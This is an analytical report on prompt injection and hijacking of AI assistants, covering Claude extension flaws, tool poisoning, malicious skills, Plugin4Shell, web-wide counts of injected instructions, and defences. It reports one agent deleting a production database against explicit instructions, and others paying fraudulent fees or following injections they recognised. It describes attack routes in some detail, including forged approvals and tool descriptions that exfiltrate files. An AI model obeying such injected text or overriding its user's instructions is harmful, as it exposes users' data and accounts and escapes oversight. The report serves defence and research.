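Koi, a company that sells tools for monitoring extensions, found that any website could send instructions to Claude's Chrome extension, which then had over three million users. The extension accepted messages from Anthropic's site so that the site could run a demonstration for new users, and it passed any prompt in those messages to Claude as the user's request. But it accepted these messages from every address ending in claude.ai, including one where another company, Arkose Labs, hosted the puzzles that test whether a visitor is human. An old version of the puzzle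 software was still online, with a flaw that let other websites run their own code at that address.

If a user simply opened a hostile page, it could therefore have made Claude read their Google Drive or send email in their name. In Koi's demonstration, the page gained lasting access to a Google account. The attack did not require Claude to read the page, unlike the one on Comet, which depended on Comet reading a Reddit comment and mistaking it for a request.

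Koi reported the flaw, which it named ShadowPrompt, on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a fix that made the extension accept messages only from claude.ai. The fixed version was 1.0.41, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions would remain exposed until Arkose Labs repaired its software, which it did on 19 February. Koi made the flaw public in March and praised Anthropic's response.

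Both flaws were ordinary programming mistakes, and both repairs work regardless of how an attacker words the prompt. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes that a vendor's trust boundary includes every site its code trusts, even if the software there belongs to someone else. After the repair, Claude's extension trusted only one site, but code other than Anthropic's could also run there.

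### The right site and a forged click

On 27 April 2026 the browser security firm LayerX reported a flaw in Claude's browser extension that became known as ClaudeBleed. Another extension could run a script on the claude.ai page, and Claude's extension would accept the script's messages because they came from claude.ai. In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and copied code from a private GitHub repository. It also emailed a summary of the user's last five messages to a stranger and deleted the sent copy.

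Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX's extension could send that confirmation through the same route as the request, so an attacker could approve the action in the user's place.

Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. The version it released on 6 May kept that part and added an approval step in Claude's side panel, which other extensions can't operate directly. LayerX got around this by starting the panel in a mode that skips approval. In May, Anthropic also restricted outside callers to nine tasks it had worded, according to The Hacker News (2026).

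Manifold Security, another security firm, then found that other extensions could forge the button click on claude.ai that starts one of the nine tasks. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension ignored the mark. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but if the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs silently.

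Manifold reported this on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it as covered by the ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. But version 1.0.80, dated 7 July, still accepted forged clicks when The Hacker News unpacked it. No patch had appeared by 14 July, although the researchers' proposed fix was one line of code.

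Anthropic's earlier fix changed what could be asked, "but not who could ask it", according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*. That still removed most of the danger, because ClaudeBleed let an attacker write any request, while the forged click only lets them choose from Anthropic's list. The extension must also be able to run on claude.ai, and most users would see an approval box, so Constantin (2026) overstates the risk in *AI agent security* by reporting that any extension can quietly hijack Claude in this way.

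Manifold classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the attacker contributes no text. Anthropic wrote the prompt and was entitled to, but nobody with the authority to start the task had done so. Claude is therefore a confused deputy even though it has read nothing hostile. The danger of injection comes afterwards, because a task that opens a mailbox makes Claude read whatever strangers have sent.

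### The box where the user types

In 2025 LayerX had already described a more general route. A chatbot's input box is usually part of the web page, so an extension that can change the page can add words to a user's request or submit one of its own. LayerX's test extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked it questions, sent the answers to an outside server and deleted the conversation. A second demonstration used the Gemini panel in Google's office software, which can search all the email and documents the user has access to.

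LayerX disclosed the Gemini problem to Google but mentions no reply or fix. It also names several extensions in the Chrome store that openly edit prompts for their users. If the gardener installs one to correct her spelling, she wants some of the words that reach the assistant to be the extension's. She has authorised it to fix "tomatos" but not to ask for her customer list, and the website receives finished text either way. A site that refused all text from extensions would also block the spelling checker and other writing tools.

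According to LayerX, 99 per cent of business users have at least one extension and 53 per cent have more than ten. LayerX concludes from this that practically everyone is exposed, but an attack requires one of those extensions to be malicious or to come under an attacker's control. LayerX also says its test extension needed no special permissions. That is technically true, but Chrome warns people when they install an extension that can read and change their data on a site.

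Malicious extensions were dangerous long before chatbots. An extension that can run on a person's webmail page can copy the mail without an assistant's help. An assistant adds the most risk when it has access that the extension lacks. In ClaudeBleed, an extension that could run only on claude.ai reached Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub through Claude, which had access to them.

### Orders from the browser to the computer

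Some assistants can also use parts of the computer that browsers don't let extensions use. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports on BragJack, a set of attacks by the firm Forever Security on Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. In each product, a component inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page owned by the vendor. Extensions aren't allowed to send commands to that component, but they can change web pages, so Forever Security's extension changed the trusted page.

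The extension's new powers depended on the product. In Chrome it could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but could not direct the AI agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension it could direct the agent but not read local files. It could do both in Comet, whose agent had the broadest powers. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. The other three findings have no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Forever Security is the only source for them, although all five vendors paid it a bounty. Nobody is known to have used the attacks against real victims.

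*ThisBash Escape*, by Gal Weizman of Forever Security, goes further with an attack on Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to the Claude application on a computer. It describes an extension that sent tasks through the user's logged-in claude.ai page and clicked the approval buttons itself. Claude at first held off installing an unfamiliar package, but installed it after the attacker sent a reassuring reply in the user's name. The package then opened the computer's calculator to prove that it could run code. The extension can be on a different computer from the one attacked, so someone who signs in to the same Claude account at home and at work could be attacked at work through their home browser.

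Claude's hesitation was sensible and would have helped if a person had been reading the reply. A cautious model can ask its user whether an odd request is genuine, but asking doesn't help when the attacker controls the channel that carries the answer.

Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch doesn't remove the cause, because other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine. In his view, a logged-in session is not evidence that the user authorised a command. Websites have relied on such sessions for decades, and they are adequate for reading a page but weak evidence that the user authorised a command to install software on another computer.

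### Amazon Q: a prompt inside the vendor's own release

The extensions so far interfered with somebody else's assistant, but in July 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a compromised version of its own coding assistant. Version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension for the editor Visual Studio Code contained a prompt instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An intruder had added the prompt to the project's public repository by exploiting a GitHub token with wider permissions than it needed.

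AWS said in its security bulletin that the added code shipped with the extension but failed to run because of a syntax error, and that it changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The intruder told 404 Media that they could have done much more damage with the access they had.

This attack targeted people who had not agreed to it, and it failed for a reason unrelated to the model, so nobody learned whether the agent would have obeyed. The agent might have refused such a destructive order, but the order would have come from an extension its user had installed, in a release that AWS had published. As with jqwik, checking where the release came from would have revealed nothing wrong.

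The intruder also did not need a prompt. An extension is a program, so someone who can alter it can add ordinary code that deletes files. The altered Cline release similarly contained an ordinary script. AWS could therefore fix the vulnerability as it would any other tampering, by controlling who can change the code it ships.

### Tool descriptions

Other components are supposed to contain text for the model. When an agent connects to a tool server through the Model Context Protocol, the server supplies a description of each tool, and the application adds these descriptions to the context so that the model can choose a tool. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, point out that applications traditionally do this before they know what the user wants. A stranger's description can therefore affect a session even if the agent never uses the tool.

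In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that an attacker can hide instructions to an agent in a tool's description, an attack it called tool poisoning. It connected Cursor to a tool that appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description also told the agent to read private files from the developer's machine and include their contents when calling the tool. Cursor asked the developer to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full description or everything the agent was about to send. Invariant also warned that a server can change a description after the user has approved it, and that one server's description can alter how an agent uses another server's tools.

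An agent has to follow some of the instructions in a service's description, or the description would be useless. If the gardener connects a weather service whose description tells the agent to give the town and the date, with the day first, the agent should do that. If the description also tells the agent to include her customer list, or how to use her mail program, it has gone beyond what she accepted by connecting the service. But no label shows which instructions she accepted, and all of them come from the server she chose.

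Felendler and colleagues cite later work on variants such as "tool squatting", in which a server impersonates a legitimate tool, and harmful updates to tools that people already trust. They also cite a study that examined 1,899 open-source servers and found eight kinds of vulnerability, only three of which were conventional software bugs.

Their own paper examines a newer design in which the agent looks up only the tools relevant to a request and writes a short program to call them. This keeps most tool descriptions and intermediate results out of the context, so less outside text reaches the model. But the program may act directly on what a tool returns, and the agent may rewrite the program in response to a tool's error messages. An outsider can influence both the results and the error messages, so some outside text can affect running code more directly. The paper identifies sixteen classes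 of attack on this design.

### Skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of work. People install skills because they want their agent to follow the instructions, so a skill has more authority than a tool description. It also runs with the user's permissions.

Malicious skills soon appeared in public collections. Trent summarises a Snyk study in which 13.4 per cent of skills had at least one critical problem, and a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 640. The two figures are compatible because Snyk's critical problems include carelessness, such as a password left in a file, whereas the later analysis counted only skills with proven bad intent. More than half of the 157 came from a single source that imitated known brands. In one campaign, called ClawHavoc, the skills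 instructed agents to fetch and run a program that stole passwords.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* recalls two of the firm's earlier findings. AIR built a malicious skill that spread until the firm could have controlled more than 26,000 agents. It also counted 925 skills in use that could be hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection against such attacks, and the first experiment reached far beyond its own machines. But that experiment shows that people install skills without reading them closely, as reviewers often neglect instruction files.

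A scanner can find a known password stealer in a skill's script, but Trent notes that traditional scanners often miss instructions written in prose. A skill for tidying a mailbox has to tell the agent to delete messages, and whether it deletes the right ones depends on what the user wanted.

### Plugin4Shell and the limits of a correct signature

Tying a plugin's listing to the version that somebody reviewed is one defense against harmful updates. Plugin4Shell, the unchecked hash in four coding agents, let anyone who controlled a plugin's repository bypass this defense. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a plugin that had been harmless for months could become harmful without the user doing anything.

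AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June 2026 and published it on 17 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had released repaired versions of their agents (Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0). As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. The missing check takes one line of code. AIR explains that marketplaces can't perform the check for the agents because the mistake happens on the user's machine.

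Checking the hash stops the attack completely. The fixes for ShadowPrompt are equally effective, and a check for real clicks would be too, if Anthropic adds one. These are conventional bugs, and the techniques for fixing them were well known, so some stayed open for months because of the vendors' priorities.

For ClaudeBleed, LayerX recommends that Claude's extension accept only messages that come from named extensions or carry a signed token, and that each approval apply to one action and expire after use. These measures could block the message route that LayerX exploited, but they would not protect the box where the user types, because an extension with permission to change that page can write there before anything is signed. Asking for approval outside the browser, on the computer where a command will run, would at least prevent the same extension from both issuing the command and approving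 it.

Tool descriptions and skills, by contrast, can be harmful even when the sender is who they claim to be. Comparing a skill with its reviewed version shows whether anyone has altered it. But if the reviewer missed a harmful sentence, every copy that passes this check will contain it.

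## What counts as an incident, and how common the attacks are

Finding a malicious skill in a public collection does not show that any agent followed it. Press coverage often ignores this difference. In July 2026, Constantin wrote about the work of four research teams under a title that called it "four July attacks". Security researchers do use "attack" for such work, but other readers could easily have thought that criminals were involved.

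### From demonstration to victim

Public cases differ in how much anyone has established about them.

| Kind of case | What the evidence establishes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Researchers made the attack work on their own accounts or machines | The doctored READMEs, 0DIN's repository |
| Confirmed vulnerability | The vendor also accepted the finding or repaired the product | EchoLeak, Comet and the Reddit comment, ShadowPrompt |
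| Attempt in the wild | Someone aimed the text at people who had not agreed to a test, with no confirmed effect | The invoice emails of October 2026, the Connecticut court filing, Amazon Q |
| Exploitation with a known victim | The attack affected someone who had not agreed to it | Cline |

This scale measures how strong the evidence for an incident is, not how dangerous the incident was. EchoLeak could have exposed a company's private documents, but no victim has come forward. The Connecticut plaintiff did try to influence a court, but with text that no AI system there would read. Even the Cline case depends on an inference about how the intruder got the token.

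Tenet's agentjacking test falls somewhere between demonstration and exploitation, because its harmless code ran at real companies that may not have agreed to it.

The hidden instruction that ICML's organisers put in submitted papers is also hard to classify, because they were enforcing a rule. But reviewers' chatbots followed it hundreds of times, and few public cases document so many successful injections outside a laboratory. This is good evidence that hidden text works on the assistants people use, at least when it asks for something small that fits the task. The success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many chatbots read the instruction and ignored it.

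### Instructions to AI systems on the public web

The most detailed count of attempts comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of injected prompts and found 27,860 matches. Because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, two reviewers sorted the matches, handling repeated text in groups, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for an AI system. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387.

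Only the Common Crawl figures can give a rate, because the researchers used the other two services to find more examples. The 12,075 instances were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, which works out to about 8 pages per million. Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. A site owner can put the same sentence on every page by changing one server setting, so the page count partly reflects how large a few sites are. Fifty-four wording templates accounted for 95 per cent of all instances.

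An assistant that mostly reads well-known sites would probably encounter such text less often than 8 times per million pages, since the rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites. The figure doesn't apply to email or bug reports, where the attacker chooses who receives the text and one message to the right company may be enough.

Very few of the instructions were meant to steal anything. The largest group, with 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt AI systems, nearly always by making them produce nonsense. In 4,093 cases, the instructions told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. A further purpose, found in 3,096 cases, was to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word, much as ICML did with its reviewers. In 1,521 cases, the instructions promoted a product, a website or a person. These figures overlap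 because one instruction could have several purposes.

Only 13 instances, on ten pages, were attempts to extract data. Nine of them targeted only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Even if all ten pages had come from Common Crawl, that would be one page in every 120 million.

Khodayari and colleagues class the disruptive instructions as offensive and the notices about copying as defensive, but some of the disruptive instructions may be defensive too. They found that the main targets of the disruptive text were crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, so one site owner might tell an AI reader to produce nonsense for the same reason another forbids copying. The 157 instructions to run harmful commands, such as deleting a database, are harder to excuse as self-defence.

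About 87 per cent of the instances were not visible to a person viewing the page. Of the rest, 236 were definitely visible, and most of the others were on pages that had changed before the researchers could check. The high share of invisible instances is weak evidence of bad intent, because much of the text was in technical fields that browsers never display, where a site owner would also naturally put an honest message to a machine. About two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained such an instruction.

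A search for known phrases finds crude attempts more easily than careful ones. It would miss the gardener's request to mention her beehives, which contains none of the usual wording, and could miss a theft phrased as a routine installation step. Khodayari and colleagues list other gaps, including instructions in languages other than English, text inside images, and pages behind a login. A site might also show the text only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler an ordinary page. The count is therefore a minimum and probably leaves out the better attacks.

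### How often models complied

To test whether this text works, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. A person read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction or pointed it out.

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out |
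|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open-source | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) |
| Medium, open-source | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) |
| Large, open-source | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) |
| Closed-source | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) |

Overall, the models complied in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the format of the page. It was 3.9 per cent when the models received plain text without any layout, and reached 8 per cent for the small models. It was 1.1 per cent for both the page's HTML code and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2 per cent for the server's complete raw response. The researchers think this is because code and structure contain clues that an instruction was hidden or out of place, and plain text loses them.

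The lowest figures make the models look more resistant than they are, however. In about a quarter of the runs with raw responses, the model failed with an error, often because the page was too long for its context. HTML caused errors in a fifth of runs. A model that produces no summary hasn't followed the instruction, but that doesn't mean it resisted. In six other runs, a model recognised the instruction as an injection and followed it anyway.

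These results are a fair guide to what happens when an assistant summarises a web page that contains a stock injection. But the models in the test had no tools and the instructions were mostly generic, so we can't use the results to predict how an agent with a mailbox and a payment card would respond to text written specifically for it.

### Signs of growth and of criminal use

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl in a post called *AI threats in the wild*. It looked for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match belonged naturally on its page, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were educational material. The rest included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems stay away. One author had added context for AI systems to use in their summaries, which Google regarded as helpful.

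Google repeated the search on several monthly snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no totals, so the increase could be a few cases or thousands. Most of the malicious text seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published working methods during 2025. It expects attempts to grow in number and quality because agents can now do more for an attacker and attackers can automate their own work.

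Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion from what the company's own systems had detected. In *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, it wrote that indirect prompt injection is "being actively weaponized". Its main example is a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Someone evidently put work into this, and the aim was to take money from shoppers. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

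Unit 42 reports that the most common aim of the instructions was irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, followed by destruction of data at 14.2 per cent and getting past content moderation at 9.5 per cent. Like Google, it gives no totals. Unit 42 classified attacks by what the attacker requested, so a single line telling an AI reader to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent that read it had a database to delete. Google found similar text and thought it unlikely to succeed.

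The figures also depend heavily on the sample. Harmful commands were only about 1 per cent of the instances Khodayari and colleagues collected. Visible text was rare in their data but the most common form in Unit 42's, at 37.8 per cent. These percentages may not hold for the whole web. A simple search could also wrongly count Unit 42's article as an attack, since it opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the examples below.

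By July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, could describe two live operations with a clear criminal purpose. In the first, a website posed as documentation for programming software and told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models without using real money. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

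The second operation imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when shown it among other web sources without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown it alone. This is reassuring for models that can check a claim against something else, but less so for an assistant that opens only the first search result.

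In these results, which Zscaler calls "measurable real-world impact", the websites were real but the affected agent was Zscaler's own test agent. The wallet named on the first site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests the payments may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person, because the site also showed its payment page to human programmers.

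The vendors' reports also overlap. A site that tried to make agents buy running shoes appears both in Unit 42's list and among the sites that Zscaler links to the fake documentation. Reports from different companies can therefore partly describe the same operator, and treating them as independent evidence could overstate a trend.

### Whether the danger is overstated

A sceptic could point out that many of the firms reporting these attacks also sell defences against them. Unit 42 and Zscaler both promote their companies' products in the same articles that describe the threat, and many of the demonstrations in earlier cases came from firms with a similar interest. Their findings may still be true, and vendors of the affected products have confirmed and repaired many of the flaws, but the firms have a reason to prefer the more dramatic word. The press often follows their wording. Help Net Security's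 *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, although at 8 pages per million they are still rare.

Demonstrated prompt injections also far outnumber those recorded as causing harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. In 89 of them, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product already on the market, and 76 of those attacks were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents caused harm in the wild, but only two of these were prompt injections.

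No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 incidents. In one of the best known of these, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. AI models assigned the causes in this catalogue. When another model labelled the 72 incidents afresh, its label for the cause matched the original in 55. The figure of two could therefore be slightly wrong, but a small error would matter little next to the gap between 76 and two.

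The researchers also rebuilt many of the incidents offline and ran five recent models on them, three times each. In the 43 rebuilt cases with instructions from an untrusted source, the share of runs ending in harm ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the cases without an attacker, every model caused harm in at least 20 per cent of runs. Some of the reported failures, including ones with an attacker, recurred only with older or weaker models. But a failed replication doesn't prove the original report wrong. Four of the injection attacks depended on a product detail that the replication had at first left out.

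Another complaint is that reports use "prompt injection" for very different bugs, including jailbreaks, forged clicks and unchecked plugin hashes, so a total that includes all of them is little help to someone deciding what to repair. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, agree that the term has become a "catch-all label", but they think it makes the attacks sound milder than they are, because injected text is now often just the first step of an attack that then stores itself in an assistant's memory or spreads to other systems.

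One review covers 36 studies and incidents and divides these attacks into seven stages. Its abstract counts at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages, while its introduction counts at least 15. Both counts show that researchers can build elaborate attacks, but not how often criminals build them, because the review combines studies with incidents.

The best reply to the sceptic is that known victims are a poor measure of how many there have been. Loss of data was the most common harm among the 72 incidents in the wild, and a deleted database is hard to miss. But 44 of the 76 demonstrated injections disclosed data instead, and someone whose data has leaked may never find out, because they still have their own copy. The catalogue also includes only actions that an agent took through a tool, so it would leave out a hidden prompt that made a chatbot write a kinder review or an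 assistant describe a false invoice as urgent.

Even a victim who suspects an attack may be unable to trace its source. According to Cai, Kim and Liu's *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), an agent's log usually records its plan and main steps, but not which piece of code first brought in the harmful text. In their example, an AI research tool gives a user a report containing false information. The log is enough to rule out the web pages and suggest that the text came from the user's own collection of documents, but not to identify which document. The text could have entered through any of 1,518 places in the program's code.

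Developers often don't keep more detailed logs because of cost or privacy, or because they didn't foresee which details would matter. Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the entry point in all eight incidents they tested it on. It works on applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, which they believe are still the majority. It doesn't cover agents such as OpenClaw, where the model chooses the next step, and which are often the ones that can do the most damage.

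Defenders of the warnings add that the past is a poor guide because agents are gaining more access and criminals are taking an interest. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security firm Proofpoint found prompt injection tools for sale by subscription on closed criminal forums. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them. So far, most of the growth in known cases has come from incidents without an attacker. The catalogue by Wang and colleagues has 13 such incidents for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Over the same two periods, incidents with an attacker increased only from 50 to 59.

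On this evidence, the sceptics are right that known harm from prompt injection is small and that agents' own mistakes have done much more. That doesn't make the flaws minor, because ICML's result and Tenet's test both involved systems in everyday use, and the injected text worked many times in each. Few attackers seem to have made money from prompt injection so far, but that could change faster than the software does.

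### What vendors agree to call a vulnerability

The public record also depends on what companies choose to admit. Wang and colleagues checked each report against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's account of the incident or an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They corrected 76 of their 253 original records and also found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. However, relying on these sources makes a case look better supported when the vendor has chosen to write about it.

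Vendors can disagree about whether a behaviour is a vulnerability. Simonovich reported the same behaviour, involving text in web addresses, to three vendors. Perplexity and Microsoft fixed it, while Google called it intended. These reports would add two to a count of confirmed vulnerabilities but three to a count of affected products.

A company can also act on a finding without confirming a vulnerability, as GitHub did when it added its warning about hidden characters. Paying a bounty without publishing an advisory, as happened in the cases Guan disclosed, also leaves little public record.

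Companies reasonably worry that a list of every sentence that had ever fooled a vendor's model would be unusable, because models can misread text in endless ways. Recording the route by which a stranger's text reached private data or a powerful tool is more practical. Microsoft did this for EchoLeak, which has one entry no matter how many differently worded emails might have exploited it.

A vendor that has classed the behaviour as intended also has little reason to look for victims, even though it often holds the records that could reveal them, as with EchoLeak.

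## The argument that these channels cannot be fully secured

Microsoft closed EchoLeak and Perplexity repaired Comet, but neither company can promise that its assistant will never again follow a stranger's text. Many security specialists doubt that anyone will be able to promise this while assistants are built on language models. Their argument has five premises:

1. A model receives instructions and data in one sequence and separates them by learned judgement.
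2. Useful agents must read text that strangers wrote, and sometimes rightly act on what it says.
3. Nobody can list the channels in advance, because each new integration adds some.
4. People can't review everything an agent reads.
5. An attacker may try many times and needs only one success.

"Fully secured" means that no text an outsider could write will ever work as an instruction. Parameterised queries meet a similar standard for SQL injection.

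### Better judgement through training

Model makers mostly accept that their products rely on learned judgement, but can reply that training keeps improving it. Some of the evidence of improvement is in system cards, the reports companies publish on their tests of a new model.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. In its review of the Mythos 5 system card, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) notes that attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time on coding tasks, compared with 2.09 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

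That is a fivefold improvement, but a low average doesn't rule out a successful attack. Opus 4.8 was one of the models in AI Now Institute's successful attack on coding agents. According to Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. That result comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not an injection test, but many injected instructions rely on such claims.

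Other companies' figures are harder to use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, an older model, reports tests of resistance to "known prompt injection attacks". If Ye and colleagues are right that models learn to recognise familiar attacks, such tests will make a model look safer than it is. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that training has made attacks on Gemini succeed less often, but gives no rates. Researchers have found that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

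Even if a model resisted all 200 attacks in a test, the true success rate of such attacks might not be zero. A model that gives way to 1.5 per cent of attacks has about a 5 per cent chance of resisting 200 independent attempts in a row. A perfect score would also reveal little about attacks unlike the ones in the test. Nobody has a way to show that training has made successful attacks impossible, though it can make them rare.

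### Marking the source of every token

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, September 2026) proposes building the separation into the model by giving every token a number for its source. The developer's instructions get 0, the model's own earlier output gets 1, the user's words and other trusted content get 2, and untrusted outside text gets 3. The application assigns the numbers. It knows where it got each piece of text, so it doesn't have to judge what the text means.

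The numbers affect attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens to process the current one. Normally, how much weight an earlier token gets depends on a score calculated from the content of both tokens. Zhang and colleagues add a term B that depends only on the two source numbers:

score = (q · k) / √d + B(source of current token, source of earlier token)

Here q and k are lists of numbers that represent the two tokens, and d is the length of each list. B starts at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative value, −δ, where the model's own output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so subtracting δ divides an untrusted token's weight, relative to the others, by e to the power of δ. If δ were 10, the factor would be about 22,000. An attacker who chooses the words still can't choose the source number.

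The researchers added this design to four small open models and trained them further. On three sets of attacks unlike those used in training, the success rate was at most 0.05 per cent. Models with the same attack training but without the new components had rates of up to 17.8 per cent. When the researchers switched off the attention term in the finished models, the rate rose as high as 98 per cent, so most of the protection came from that term.

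They also tried two attacks designed with full access to the internals of one of the models. The first succeeded 51 per cent of the time against the undefended model and 1.4 per cent against the defended one. The second attack's success rate fell from about 48 per cent to 1.6 or 0.9 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

These results weaken the claim that a model can separate instructions from data only by judging their wording. But the researchers made the task easier than it would be in practice. In their training examples and the matching test set, the harmless document had source number 2 and only the attack inserted into it had number 3, so the labels already marked where the attack was. An application that fetches the gardener's page can determine only that all of it came from the web. If it marks the whole page as untrusted, the model will ignore the request about the beehives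 but will also have trouble reading about the tomatoes.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate outside content as strongly as an attack. They suggest finer grades of trust, or weaker suppression combined with a detector. They tested whether the models stayed useful on 805 general requests, and three of the four did about as well as the originals or better. Because the requests were general, the test doesn't show how well a model can use a document marked as untrusted.

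Increasing δ would not solve the problem. With an infinite δ, untrusted text could not influence the answer, so the model couldn't summarise it either. With any finite δ, the text still has some influence, and the model has to judge what to do with it. A design could avoid this only by letting facts through while blocking instructions, but English has no marker that distinguishes the two.

### Text that an agent should act on

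Knowing where a piece of text came from also isn't enough to determine whether an agent should act on it, because that depends on what the user asked for, as with the gardener's planting schedule.

Recommendations are a harder case because the user wants the agent to be influenced by what sellers publish. Wang and colleagues, in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested what happens when a seller's content also contains directions for the agent. They used GPT-5 as a personal assistant that could see the user's needs and preferences, and six models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the users. Each user chose from three options. The seller could not change the facts about its product or see anything about the user. It could only tell the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the user cared about and offer help with the next steps.

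The directions made the simulated users choose the product more often in all 18 combinations of user model and test environment. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. Real people might be harder to sway. In a third of the tasks, the product was worse and more expensive than the alternatives, though it always met the user's basic requirements.

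Suppose the gardener asks an agent to find a heater for her greenhouse. If a maker's page says its heater suits tomato seedlings and she grows them, the agent should tell her. But it might tell her the same thing because the page instructed it to find a reason for her to buy the heater. Every sentence in its answer could still be true, so checking for falsehoods would not reveal that the agent was working for the maker.

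A developer could respond by telling the model to be warier of outside text. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, by Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), gives a reason to doubt that this helps much. They studied how models refuse unsafe requests, not how they handle injections, but the problem has the same form. They borrowed a measure from psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm:

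d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. A hit is a refused unsafe request, and a false alarm is a refused safe one. Across 13 models, d′ depended heavily on the model. Changing the system prompt affected d′ much less and mainly changed how readily the model refused. The evidence is more limited for the three most advanced models, which the researchers tested on only about 30 requests each.

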